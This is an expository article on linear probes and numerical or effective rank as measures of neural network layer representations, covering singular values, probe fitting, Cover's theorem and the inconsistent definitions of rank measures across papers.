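# Linear probes and numerical rank as measures of what a neural network layer has learned

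## Activations, singular values and two meanings of representation quality

Researchers use linear probes and numerical rank to find out what a neural network has learned at a given layer. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the input, such as the object in a photograph, from the numbers inside one layer. Its accuracy is the share of new examples that it labels correctly. Numerical rank is a count of the independent directions in which those numbers vary by more than a chosen amount. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) proposed using probes to monitor every layer of a network. Rank is a much older idea from linear algebra. *The Tunnel Effect* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2023) plotted both measures layer by layer for several image classifiers.

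Both measurements start from the same table of numbers, but they rest on different ideas of what makes a layer good.

### The activation matrix

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, forms weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, and passes the new list on. Training adjusts the weights. After training, the weights are fixed, so a layer always produces the same list of numbers for a given input. These numbers are the layer's activations for that input. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, write the activations for each input x as a vector of d real numbers. Each of the d positions is a feature of the layer.

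A vector of d numbers is also a point in d-dimensional space. Feeding n inputs through the network and stacking the resulting vectors as rows gives the activation matrix A, with n rows and d columns. A thousand photographs and a layer with 512 features give a 1,000 by 512 matrix, or equally a cloud of 1,000 points in 512-dimensional space. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) uses the same layout for brain recordings, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each neuron.

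Many layers do not produce a single vector per input, so the researcher has to choose what a row is. A layer in an image network typically holds a stack of small grids, called channels. One early layer of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has 256 channels of 28 by 28 positions, or 200,704 numbers per photograph. Alain and Bengio pooled each channel over the whole grid, leaving 256 features. For another network, whose first layers had a few million features, they kept the same random subset of features for every image. A language model holds a separate vector for each token (a word or a piece of one). *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) averages a text's token vectors to form its row, while *LUMOS* (2026) uses the last token's vector.

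The choice of rows affects what the cloud describes. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) measured language models first with the tokens of a single prompt as the rows, and then with one averaged row for each of many prompts. The first cloud shows how widely a layer spreads the tokens of one text, and the second shows how far apart it places different texts.

### Singular values as the spread of a cloud

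The singular values of A describe the shape of the cloud. For a direction given by a vector v of length one, the product Av lists the coordinates of the n points along that direction. The length of Av, which is the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates, measures how far the cloud extends that way. The first singular value, σ1, is the largest such length, and v1 is a direction that attains it. The second, σ2, is the largest length among directions perpendicular to v1. Repeating this step, with each new direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones, until no directions remain gives the full list of singular values, σ1 ≥ σ2 ≥ σ3 and so on, none of them negative. This list is called the spectrum. Agron (2026), in *Singular Value Decomposition*, derives the decomposition in this order and describes the singular values as the half-lengths of the perpendicular axes of an ellipsoid.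 For a table of data, that ellipsoid has the shape of the cloud.

For example, suppose four inputs have activations (2, 1), (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (−2, −1) on two features. The points stretch along the rising diagonal. Their squared coordinates add up to 18 along that diagonal and 2 across it, so the singular values are √18 ≈ 4.24 and √2 ≈ 1.41, and the cloud is three times as long as it is wide.

Statisticians describe the same shape with the covariance matrix, a d-by-d table that records how each pair of features varies together. To get it, first centre the data by subtracting from each column its own mean, which moves the middle of the cloud to the origin without changing its shape. The covariance matrix is then AᵀA/n, where Aᵀ is A with rows and columns exchanged. Its eigenvectors, the directions that the matrix stretches without turning, are the same v1, v2 and so on. Its eigenvalues,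 the amounts of stretch, are

λi = σi² / n.

Each eigenvalue is the variance of the cloud along one axis. The four points above already have column means of zero, so their variances are 18/4 = 4.5 and 2/4 = 0.5. *Bayesian Matrix Decomposition and Applications* (2023) divides by n, while Agron divides by n − 1. This choice doesn't affect the relative sizes, since it changes every eigenvalue by the same factor. Eigenvalues are proportional to the squares of the singular values, so a ratio of 3 to 1 between singular values becomes 9 to 1 between eigenvalues, and a direction with a thousandth of the largest singular value has a millionth of the largest eigenvalue. Anyone who counts directions above some fraction of the largest value therefore has to say whether the fraction applies to singular values or eigenvalues.

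Singular values also depend on whether the data are centred. Adding 100 to both features of all four points moves the cloud far from the origin without changing its shape. The first singular value rises from 4.24 to about 283, because it now mostly reflects the distance to the origin, and the second stays at 1.41. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which measures the spread of language-model outputs, similarly reports that the mean direction dominates the spectrum of uncentred embeddings.

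### Exact rank, and why it fails on measured data

The exact rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. It also equals the number of nonzero singular values and cannot exceed the smaller of n and d. The rank is 1 if every point of a cloud lies exactly on one line through the origin, and 2 if the points all lie on a plane through the origin but not all on one such line.

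Exact rank gives very little information about measured data because it counts every nonzero singular value equally, however small. For example, a cloud of points in a plane with singular values 10 and 0.01 has exact rank 2, the same as a perfectly round cloud. Yet it looks like a line, because it is a thousand times longer than it is wide, and its short axis holds only about one millionth of the total variance.

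Such tiny singular values are normal. Thibeault, Allard and Desrosiers (2022), in *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems*, point out that a square matrix of real numbers drawn at random from a continuous distribution has full rank with probability one. They examined the connection tables of 679 real networks, from brain wiring to social networks, and found that the exact rank was often comparable to the full size of the table. A measure that gives less weight to small singular values was generally less than a tenth of that size. Ubaru, Saad and Seghouane (2016), in *Fast estimation of approximate matrix ranks using spectral densities*, describe the matrices in data analysis as usually consisting of a low-rank matrix plus a small disturbance, which may be noise or floating-point error. The sum generally has full rank even though a low-rank matrix approximates it well.

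Rounding alone can raise a matrix's rank. In exact arithmetic, the rows (1, 3) and (0.1, 0.3) lie on one line, so their matrix has rank 1. Computers that store numbers in binary cannot represent 0.1 or 0.3 exactly. In standard double precision, the stored second row misses the line by less than one part in 10¹⁶, which gives the stored matrix an exact rank of 2. In *RankMe*, Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) reject the count of non-zero singular values for this reason, calling it "too rigid for practical scenarios". Every practical substitute either ignores singular values below some cutoff or gives the small ones less weight.

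### Linear classifiers and separable classes

Each point also has a class label, which a linear classifier is trained to predict. The classifier has d weights and one constant for each class. To score a class, it multiplies each feature of an activation vector h by the corresponding weight, then adds the products and the constant. It predicts the class with the highest score. Alain and Bengio write this as softmax(Wh + b), where softmax turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order. With two classes, the classifier's boundary is flat (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three), with one predicted class on each side. Two classes are linearly separable if some flat boundary puts every point on the correct side.

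Separability depends on how a layer arranges information as well as on whether the information is there. Suppose that the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are red and the points (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are blue. A point's position determines its colour, but no straight line separates the two colours. If we add the product of the two coordinates as a third feature, a flat plane can separate them, because the product is 1 for red points and −1 for blue ones. The first two features already determine the third, so it adds no information. Alain and Bengio draw the same distinction for whole networks. No layer can recover information about the input that the previous layer lost, but they found that linear classifiers did better on deeper layers. They explain that a network builds representations that are convenient to compute with, which is a separate matter from how much information those representations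 contain.

A boundary that fits the points used to find it may still classify new points poorly. In a plane, a line can separate three points under any assignment of two labels, unless all three points lie on one line. Similarly, a linear classifier with 512 features can fit arbitrary labels on 513 inputs, barring special alignments. Researchers therefore fit the classifier on some of the labelled examples and measure its accuracy on the rest, called the held-out data.

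Held-out examples usually come from the same source as the training examples, while out-of-distribution data differ from what the network saw in training. Masarczyk and colleagues, for instance, trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and then fitted linear classifiers on their layers to distinguish between ten classes taken from another set, CIFAR-100. Only the linear classifiers were trained on the new classes. This tests whether a layer preserves distinctions that the network was not trained to make.

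### Two meanings of quality

Papers on neural networks often refer to the "quality" of a layer's representation, which can mean at least two things. One is whether a simple model, such as a linear classifier, can recover a wanted label from the activations, which probes measure. The other is how many directions the layer uses substantially, which rank measures. Skean and colleagues list both among metrics of "representation quality", with singular values and "effective rank" under geometry and performance on downstream goals in a separate category.

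Computing rank, unlike training a probe, requires no labels. Rank therefore appealed to Garrido and colleagues, who wanted to judge image networks trained without labels, on datasets with too few labelled examples to fit a classifier. But this also means that rank cannot depend on which property the labels describe. An activation matrix has only one spectrum, while probe accuracy can differ for each property tested. Lee and colleagues describe an example from a network trained on move records of the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished white pieces from black ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. Relabelling the pieces did not change the activations, so it could not have changed any measure of their rank.

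A cloud can score high on one kind of quality and low on the other. If the class of each point in the earlier cloud, with singular values 10 and 0.01, depends only on which side of the long axis it falls, a linear classifier that uses only the short axis labels every point correctly. Yet a count of directions with a cutoff of 0.1 gives 1 and leaves out the only direction that matters for the label. If a layer's 50 features are instead independent random noise, all 50 directions have similar spread, so its rank is as high as it can be, but a classifier does no better than guessing on held-out data. These are extreme cases, and trained networks may well behave more regularly. Only experiments can show whether they do, because the definitions don't tie the two numbers together.

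### The name "effective rank"

Readers who go to the literature will find "effective rank" attached to several formulas that give different answers. Thibeault and colleagues tabulate seven. From here on, each measure keeps one name:

- **Numerical rank** is the number of singular values above a stated cutoff, and the tolerance is that cutoff as a fraction of σ1. Chun and colleagues use "effective rank" for a count of this kind.
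- **Srank** is the smallest number of singular values whose sum reaches a set share, usually 99%, of the total. It is the "effective rank" of *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020).
- **Entropy rank** is the exponential of the Shannon entropy (a measure of how evenly a total is shared out) of the singular values, scaled to sum to one. Garrido and colleagues call it both "effective rank" and RankMe.
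- **Participation ratio** is the squared sum of the covariance eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. In *Differential Functionalism* (2026) this is the "effective rank".

*A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) applies the entropy formula to the covariance eigenvalues instead of the singular values. This changes the result because the eigenvalues are proportional to the squared singular values. For the four points on the diagonal, with singular values 4.24 and 1.41, the entropy rank is 1.75 with singular values and 1.38 with eigenvalues, and the participation ratio is 1.22. A paper could report any of the three as the effective rank of those points.

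Abbreviations also vary in meaning between papers. In Thibeault and colleagues, "srank" is the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, which is 1.11 for the same four points. Their "erank" is the entropy rank, but *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) uses "erank" for a participation-ratio formula. Comparing ranks from different papers therefore requires checking the formulas first.

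## How a linear probe is trained and what its accuracy measures

A linear probe has its own weights, so its accuracy depends on how a researcher fits it as well as on the layer under study.

### Fitting a probe

The researcher first freezes the network so that training the probe doesn't change the network's weights. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers because they take readings at many places without disturbing what they measure. The researcher then runs labelled inputs through the network once and stores each layer's activation matrix with the labels. Storing the activations saves time because fitting the probe takes many passes over the same data. Alain and Bengio could run about 100 examples per second through ResNet-50, but could read 6,000 per second from disk.

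The stored examples fall into three parts: a training set for fitting the probe's weights, a validation set for choosing its settings, and a test set for the final score. If w_c and b_c are the probe's weights and constant for class c, the softmax probability of that class for an activation vector h is

p_c(h) = exp(w_c · h + b_c) / Σ_j exp(w_j · h + b_j).

Fitting a probe means finding the weights that minimise cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the training examples, where p is the probability that the probe assigns to the correct class. For a single example, the loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 4.6 when p is 0.01, so confident mistakes increase the average most. The loss is convex in the weights, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. Probes with several layers lack this property, which is partly why Alain and Bengio considered them premature.

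Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights, known as L2 regularisation. Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *geo-eval-harness*, compared 100 vision models on satellite and aerial images with probes that minimise

cross-entropy + ‖W‖² / (2Cn),

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights and n is the number of training examples. A small C means a strong penalty. Without any penalty, the best weights may not exist. If some flat boundary separates the training classes perfectly, doubling every weight and constant makes each correct prediction more confident and lowers the loss again, without end.

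C has to be chosen using data the probe was not trained on, because the training loss is always lowest with the weakest penalty. Lehmann and colleagues fit one probe for each of 40 values between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁴, keep the value with the best validation score, refit on the training and validation sets together, and score the probe on the test set. *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026) follows a similar procedure for models of brain scans but skips the refit, and it also chooses C without using the test set.

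### The first probing experiments

Alain and Bengio first placed probes before and after each operation in a small network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In the trained network, the probes' test error fell after almost every operation. But the probes also did well before training, when the weights were random, with error falling from 8% near the input to 2% deeper in the network.

They then probed a trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, where random guessing gives an error of 0.999. The probe on the input image had an error of 0.99. The errors after each of the network's 16 blocks were as follows.

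| Blocks | Features per image | Probe error on validation images |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 256 | 0.94, 0.89, 0.88 |
| 4–7 | 512 | 0.87, 0.82, 0.79, 0.76 |
| 8–13 | 1,024 | 0.77, 0.69, 0.67, 0.62, 0.57, 0.51 |
| 14–16 | 2,048 | 0.41, 0.39, 0.31 |

The later probes had more features, which could explain some of the improvement. The extra features cannot explain all of it, because the error also fell within each group of blocks, where the number of features stayed the same. The error rose slightly when the number of features increased from 512 to 1,024.

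For Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, Alain and Bengio gave every probe 1,000 randomly chosen features. The probes were therefore the same size but covered different shares of their layers, since one layer had about 4,000 features and another had 426,320. After two weeks of training, the probes' error again fell smoothly with depth. This regularity surprised them because training directly encourages linear separability only at the last layer.

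Alain and Bengio also used probes to find a fault. They built a network of 128 layers, too deep to train normally, and added a connection that bypassed the first half. The network learned to classify digits, but the probes showed that the bypassed half carried no useful signal, which could not be seen from the falling training loss.

Probe accuracy does not rise steadily with depth in every network. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, fitted more than 144,000 probes to vision and language models trained for general use, and found that the last layer's output was often not the best place to probe. The models were transformers, which consist of blocks with several internal steps. Across 270 pairs of a vision model and a dataset, the best probe used activations from the middle of a block's feedforward part in 64.8%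 of cases, and a block's final output in only 5.9%. The feedforward activation vectors are generally longer than the block's output, so here too the better probe often had more weights.

### Why accuracy can rise when information cannot

A layer cannot recover information that the previous layer lost. This follows from the data processing inequality. If Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y), where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Having information is different from being able to use it, which Alain and Bengio illustrate by comparing a picture of a lion with a listing of an image file's bytes. The listing contains more information, but only the picture lets a person spot the lion in time to react.

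The four coloured points from earlier show the difference exactly. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are red, while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are blue, which is the XOR pattern. If all four are equally likely, position gives one full bit of information about colour. A linear classifier computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and predicts red when the result is positive. The two red scores add up to 2b, and so do the two blue scores. A perfect classifier would need 2b to be positive for the red points and zero or negative for the blue points, which is impossible. Predicting red when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1 gets only (−1, −1) wrong, so the best linear classifier is 75% accurate.

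Fitting a probe by cross-entropy does not produce that line, because the loss is lowest when both weights and the constant are zero. Every point then gets a probability of one half.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this idea into a general definition. Let V be the set of predictors that an observer may use. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest expected value of −log p that any predictor in V achieves for the label Y when it sees X, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest value without seeing X. The usable information is the difference:

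I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible predictor, this equals mutual information. If V contains only linear classifiers with a softmax, H_V(Y | X) is the expected cross-entropy of the best possible probe. The XOR points have one bit of mutual information but zero bits of linearly usable information. Adding the product of the coordinates as a third feature, as before, raises the linearly usable information to one bit. Xu and colleagues give another example, decryption, which adds no information to an encrypted message but makes the message much easier to use. *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (2020) shows that a closely related quantity never exceeds mutual information, so low probe accuracy cannot prove that a label's information is missing from a layer.

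Probe accuracy measures how well a linear classifier can recover a label, and another kind of classifier may rank networks differently. Lehmann and colleagues also tried a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the most common label among the five training images with the closest activations. Linear probes scored 15.3 points higher on average. The two methods also ranked the 100 models differently, with a Kendall correlation of 0.60 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation).

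A layer can make labels easier to recover without learning anything. Ghosal, Mahankali and Sun (2022), in *Randomly Initialized One-Layer Neural Networks Make Data Linearly Separable*, proved that a wide enough layer with random weights can, with high probability, make two sets of points linearly separable. This result fits the low error of the probes on the untrained MNIST network.

### Cover's count of separable labellings

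Sometimes a probe separates its training examples simply because it has many features. In *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964), Thomas Cover calculated how often this happens. Take n points in d dimensions, and suppose that they are in general position, meaning that every set of d or fewer points is linearly independent. Points drawn at random from a continuous distribution satisfy this with probability one. There are 2ⁿ ways to give each point one of two labels. The number of labellings that a flat boundary through the origin can separate is

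S(n, d) = 2 · Σ_{k=0}^{d−1} (n−1 choose k).

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds one point at a time. Take a separable labelling of the first n points. If some separating boundary passes through the new point, a slight tilt puts that point on either side, so the old labelling yields two new ones. Otherwise it yields only one. Forcing the boundary through a given point removes one dimension of freedom, so S(n, d − 1) of the old labellings yield two. Hence

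S(n + 1, d) = S(n, d) + S(n, d − 1),

and repeating this step from a single point, which has two labellings, produces the formula. The underlying geometry is much older. Cover and Efron (1967), in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, credit it to Ludwig Schläfli, who in the 19th century counted the regions into which planes through the origin divide space.

If n is at most d, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and equals 2ⁿ⁻¹, so S(n, d) = 2ⁿ and every labelling is separable. If n = 2d, the sum includes the first half of the coefficients. By symmetry, these add up to half of the total, so half of all labellings are separable.

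These results are for boundaries through the origin. A probe's constant b lets the boundary move away from the origin, which has the same effect as adding a feature that always equals 1. The formula then applies with d + 1 in place of d, provided that no d + 1 of the points lie on one flat surface. A probe with a constant can therefore separate any labelling of up to d + 1 points, and half of the labellings of 2(d + 1) points. It can separate S(4, 3) = 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings of the four XOR points. The two it cannot separate are the XOR colouring and the same colouring with red and blue swapped.

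When d is large, random labellings change abruptly from almost always separable to almost never separable as the number of inputs grows. For a probe with 512 features and a constant, a random labelling of 900 inputs is separable with probability above 99.99%. At 1,026 inputs the probability is exactly one half, and at 1,150 it is about 0.01%. Perfect training accuracy on 900 examples is therefore no evidence that the layer's features are related to the labels.

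A perfect fit to the training examples also doesn't determine how a probe will classify new ones. Cover calls a new point ambiguous if one separating boundary puts it in the first class and another puts it in the second. By Cover's formula, with 1,026 randomly labelled inputs and 512 features, a new point is ambiguous for about 95% of the separable labellings. The calculation leaves out any tendency of points to cluster by class. Trained layers often produce such clusters, so a probe can classify new examples well even when it has more features than training examples. Held-out accuracy can detect this, but training accuracy can't, because the theorem guarantees a perfect fit in that case whether or not the points cluster.

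Alain and Bengio warned that a probe able to fit random labels would make the measurements "entirely meaningless", which was one reason they reduced the number of features. Cover's theorem depends on the number of dimensions that the points span, which can be smaller than the number of columns. Garrido and colleagues use this to argue that a higher rank allows higher training accuracy, but they had to check by experiment that test accuracy rises too.

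### Choices that change the held-out score

Changing only the penalty can shift held-out accuracy by more than the gap between good models. Lehmann and colleagues varied the penalty setting C from 10⁻⁷ to 10² for five models on five datasets, and test accuracy moved by between 11.7 and 38.5 points. Fixing C at 1, the default in the widely used software library scikit-learn, lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average and by as much as 7.8. The best value was typically about 0.006 for one model and 2.5 for another, so any fixed value favours some models. The average scores of the top five models were within 1.2 points of each other.

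Searching over C helps only if the range is wide enough. In *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (2026), a study of models for electrical brain recordings, 45 of the 120 selected probes used the smallest or largest C tested, so a better value may have been outside the range.

The penalty also makes the score depend on the scale of the features. If a feature shrinks to a tenth of its size, the probe needs ten times the weight to get the same effect from it, and the penalty on that weight grows a hundredfold. Without a penalty, the probe could rescale its weights and keep the same score. A penalised probe therefore tends to give little influence to directions in which the activations vary little, even when one of them separates the classes.

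The usual remedy is to standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the training set. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) does this because differences in scale can make comparisons across layers less reliable, and notes that most earlier probing work, including Alain and Bengio's, used raw activations. Standardising gives the features equal variance, but it doesn't make the singular values equal. In the first example, the four points along the diagonal already had equal variance on both features, yet their cloud was three times as long as it was wide.

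The number of labelled examples matters at both stages. *GENEB* (2026), a comparison of models for DNA sequences, fitted probes on the full data, on ten examples per class, and on one example per class. Scores fell sharply in the two smaller settings, but the models' ranking changed little for typical values of C.

A small test set makes the measured accuracy uncertain. For an accuracy p on m test examples, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/m), or 3.1 points at 55% accuracy on 993 examples. Lehmann and colleagues repeatedly resampled the test predictions and obtained a typical margin of 3.0 points on a dataset of that size and 0.7 points on one with 5,400 test images. When they compared pairs of their ten best models on single datasets, the margins overlapped 73% of the time. A paired comparison could still find a difference between models whose margins overlap, because they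 share the same test images.

Accuracy can also be high only because one class is common. If 90% of the examples in a two-class task belong to one class, a probe that always predicts that class has 90% accuracy. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies within each class, is 50%. *IConE* (2026) reports balanced accuracy on medical images for this reason.

Other metrics evaluate the probabilities instead of the predicted classes. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of models for tissue images, compared discrimination (whether positive cases get higher scores than negative ones) with calibration (whether predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time). On images like those in training, changing the probe's details had little effect on comparisons of discrimination but did affect comparisons of calibration.

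A probe's score also has to be compared with a suitable baseline. Schumacher, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification*, gave three language models sensor readings and similar data as text and plots. They measured F1, which combines the share of a class's examples that a classifier finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are correct. When the models answered in words, their average F1 over six datasets was 0.15 to 0.26. Probes on their activations reached 0.61 to 0.67, compared with 0.20 from always naming the most common class. But probes on a network with random weights reached 0.58, so most of the advantage over always naming the most common class did not depend on training the network. Control tasks, which give the probe arbitrary labels to learn, test for a related problem.

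### Probe accuracy and performance after fine-tuning

Researchers often want to know whether a network with high probe accuracy will also be useful after fine-tuning, which trains the network's own weights further. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, using five groups of language models, 38 in total, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters each. Within each group, the models differed only in weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. The researchers fitted probes at each layer to classify film reviews as positive or negative and news articles into four topics. They then fine-tuned 32 of the models on tasks that included mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension.

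Models with higher weight decay generally had higher probe accuracy, at every layer and in all five groups. Han and colleagues also found that, across models, probe accuracy at the best layer was "strongly positively correlated" with average accuracy after fine-tuning. The usual measure, loss on held-out text before fine-tuning, predicted that accuracy less reliably. In the group with the longest training, the model with a weight decay of 0.1 had the lowest loss, 2.609, but the models with 0.3 and 1.0, whose losses were 2.621 and 2.706, both did better after fine-tuning.

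These results suggest that simple probes can indicate which version of a model will learn new tasks well, even when the probes' labels have little to do with those tasks. They do not show that linear separability causes the improvement, because weight decay also reduced overfitting and lowered the rank of some weight matrices, and either effect could have helped. Han and colleagues describe these explanations as correlational. The groups were also small, with three to ten fine-tuned models each.

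Lehmann and colleagues compared frozen and fine-tuned networks more directly, on a task where the model labels every part of an image. They ranked ten models with the networks frozen and again after training all the weights. The Kendall correlation between the two rankings was 0.69, which means about 38 of the 45 pairs of models kept their order. The frozen networks fed a decoder with several layers instead of a linear probe, so this correlation is only a rough guide to how well a probe would have predicted the final ranking.

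## Rules for counting the directions a layer uses

Measuring rank requires a rule for turning the singular values into one number. Some rules count the singular values above a cutoff. Others count how many of the largest values are needed to reach a set share of the total, or combine all the values without a cutoff. The same layer can score 5 under one rule and 66 under another.

### Singular values above a cutoff

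The numerical rank at tolerance t is

the number of i for which σi > t · σ1.

At a tolerance of 0.001, a direction counts if the cloud extends more than a thousandth as far along it as along the longest axis. Because the cutoff is proportional to σ1, multiplying every activation by the same number doesn't change the count. The idea comes from numerical computing, and Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, cite a 1976 Stanford report by Gene Golub, Virginia Klema and Gilbert Stewart for it.

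Researchers who don't choose a tolerance get the default of their software. NumPy and PyTorch's *torch.linalg.matrix_rank*, the rank functions of two popular Python libraries, both count the singular values above

σ1 × max(n, d) × ε.

Here ε is machine epsilon, the gap between 1 and the next larger number the number format can store. In single precision, which uses 32 bits per number, ε is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. With 5,000 inputs and 512 features, the default tolerance is then about 0.0006.

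Kern (2008), one of NumPy's developers, pointed out in *Reference to algorithm for matrix rank*, a message to a programmers' mailing list, that the standard textbook by Golub and Charles Van Loan uses only ε × σ1. MATLAB also multiplied by the larger dimension, max(n, d), and Kern did not know why. One reason is that rounding errors can build up over the longer calculations that a large matrix needs. In a 2012 discussion, *Matrix rank default tolerance*, NumPy's developers considered the version with the larger dimension, partly because it matched MATLAB and the textbook *Numerical Recipes*.

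NumPy's default tolerance is meant to separate genuine singular values from rounding error. It does not account for noise in the inputs or for which directions a network needs. When the data have errors larger than rounding error, NumPy's documentation recommends setting the tolerance near the size of those errors, and using an absolute cutoff if the errors are absolute.

PyTorch accepts both an absolute and a relative cutoff and applies the larger one. By default, the count doesn't depend on the scale of the activations. It does if the user sets only an absolute cutoff, because PyTorch then ignores the relative one.

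### Feature rank and the scale of the activations

Lyle and colleagues chose an absolute cutoff on purpose. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, such as points in a video game. Their measure, feature rank, is

the number of i for which σi / √n > 0.01,

computed on the activations of the network's last hidden layer. The definition allows any cutoff, and 0.01 is the value they used in their experiments.

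Dividing by √n makes samples of different sizes comparable. Each σi² is a sum of n squared coordinates, so σi grows roughly in proportion to √n as more inputs are drawn from the same source. Dividing by √n gives the root-mean-square coordinate along the direction, which converges as n grows. Lyle and colleagues prove that the count also converges for almost every cutoff.

Feature rank does not divide the singular values by the largest, σ1, so that it can detect a layer whose activations all shrink towards zero. This can happen in games where rewards are rare, since a network that keeps predicting zero reward is nearly always right. In an idealised model with no rewards, the activations provably tend to zero for every input, so the feature rank falls to 0. Srank is a relative measure, so shrinking all the activations by the same factor does not change it. Under some further assumptions, it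 tends to 1 in this model.

The drawback is that feature rank also depends on the scale of the activations. Suppose the values of σi / √n are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, each 90% of the one before. Then 44 of them exceed 0.01. Multiplying all the original activations by ten raises the count to 66, and dividing them by ten lowers it to 22, although the shape of the cloud stays the same. Two layers whose clouds have identical shapes can therefore have different feature ranks if their activations differ in size.

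Leaving out the division by √n would have a similar effect, raising the count for the values above from 44 to 96. Lyle and colleagues say they measured agents on 57 Atari games by sampling 50,000 game states and counting singular values above 0.01, but they don't mention the division. Anyone reproducing the measurement has to find out whether the code included it.

Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, tracked five rank measures in reinforcement learning and classified each as relative or absolute. Their appendix labels both feature rank and the PyTorch default as absolute. This is right for feature rank, but the formula they give for the PyTorch default divides each singular value by σ1 × n before comparing it with ε, so it is relative. Multiplying the activations by ten multiplies both σi and σ1 by ten, so the ratio stays the same.

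### Counting up to a share of the total

Another approach is to ask how many of the largest directions together account for nearly all of the spread. The 99% variance count is the smallest k for which

(σ1² + … + σk²) / (σ1² + … + σd²) ≥ 0.99.

If the columns are centred, this count is the number of principal components (the axes of the cloud, in order of variance) needed to explain 99% of the variance. If we keep each point's coordinates along the first k axes and set the rest to zero, the total squared error is the sum of the squares of the coordinates set to zero. The count is therefore also the smallest number of directions that can reproduce the activation matrix with at most 1% squared error.

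Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) called this rule "approximate rank" in *Harnessing Structures for Value-Based Planning and Reinforcement Learning*. They applied it to tables of the long-run reward expected from each action in each state, not to activations. For balancing a pendulum, the table had 2,500 states and 1,000 actions but an approximate rank of 7.

*Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) brought a similar rule to activations and cited Yang and colleagues for it, but without the squares. Its srank is the smallest k for which

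(σ1 + … + σk) / (σ1 + … + σd) ≥ 0.99.

Srank doesn't square the singular values, so it gives more weight to directions with small ones. It is therefore never below the 99% variance count and can be far above it. Unlike the variance count, it isn't tied to reconstruction error, as Moalla and colleagues point out. Srank still became a standard measure in reinforcement learning. *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL* (Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) uses the same formula and 99% threshold.

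Like "effective rank", the names of these rules mean different things in different papers. Moalla and colleagues use the 99% variance count in their main results and call it "feature rank", the name that Lyle and colleagues gave to a different measure. In *On the Necessity of Attention-FFN Split in Vision Transformers*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) call the number of directions that explain 95% of the variance "effective rank". They credit this measure partly to Olivier Roy and Martin Vetterli, whose effective rank is the entropy rank.

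Kim and colleagues then divide the count by the largest value it could take, which is the number of features when there are more inputs than features. One of their networks has 128 features and a normalised rank of 0.375, so 48 directions explain 95% of its variance. Normalising helps to compare layers of different widths, but a wider layer that uses the same number of directions gets a lower score.

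### Measures without a cutoff

The remaining measures need not give whole numbers. Del Giudice (2020), in a tutorial on measures of this kind, explains that they give the number of perpendicular dimensions with equal variance that would match the actual, unequal spread. Ten equally long axes score 10, and ten axes of very unequal length score less, by an amount that depends on the formula.

**Entropy rank.** To compute it, first turn the singular values into shares, pi = σi / (σ1 + … + σd), and then take

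exp(−Σ pi log pi).

The sum, with its minus sign, is the Shannon entropy of the shares. It is zero if one share is 1 and the rest are 0, and largest if all shares are equal.

Roy and Vetterli proposed this measure for signal processing in *The Effective Rank* (2007). They wanted to adjust the settings of a signal model until a certain matrix lost rank. Exact rank jumps from one whole number to the next, so it gives standard optimisation methods no slope to follow, whereas entropy rank changes smoothly.

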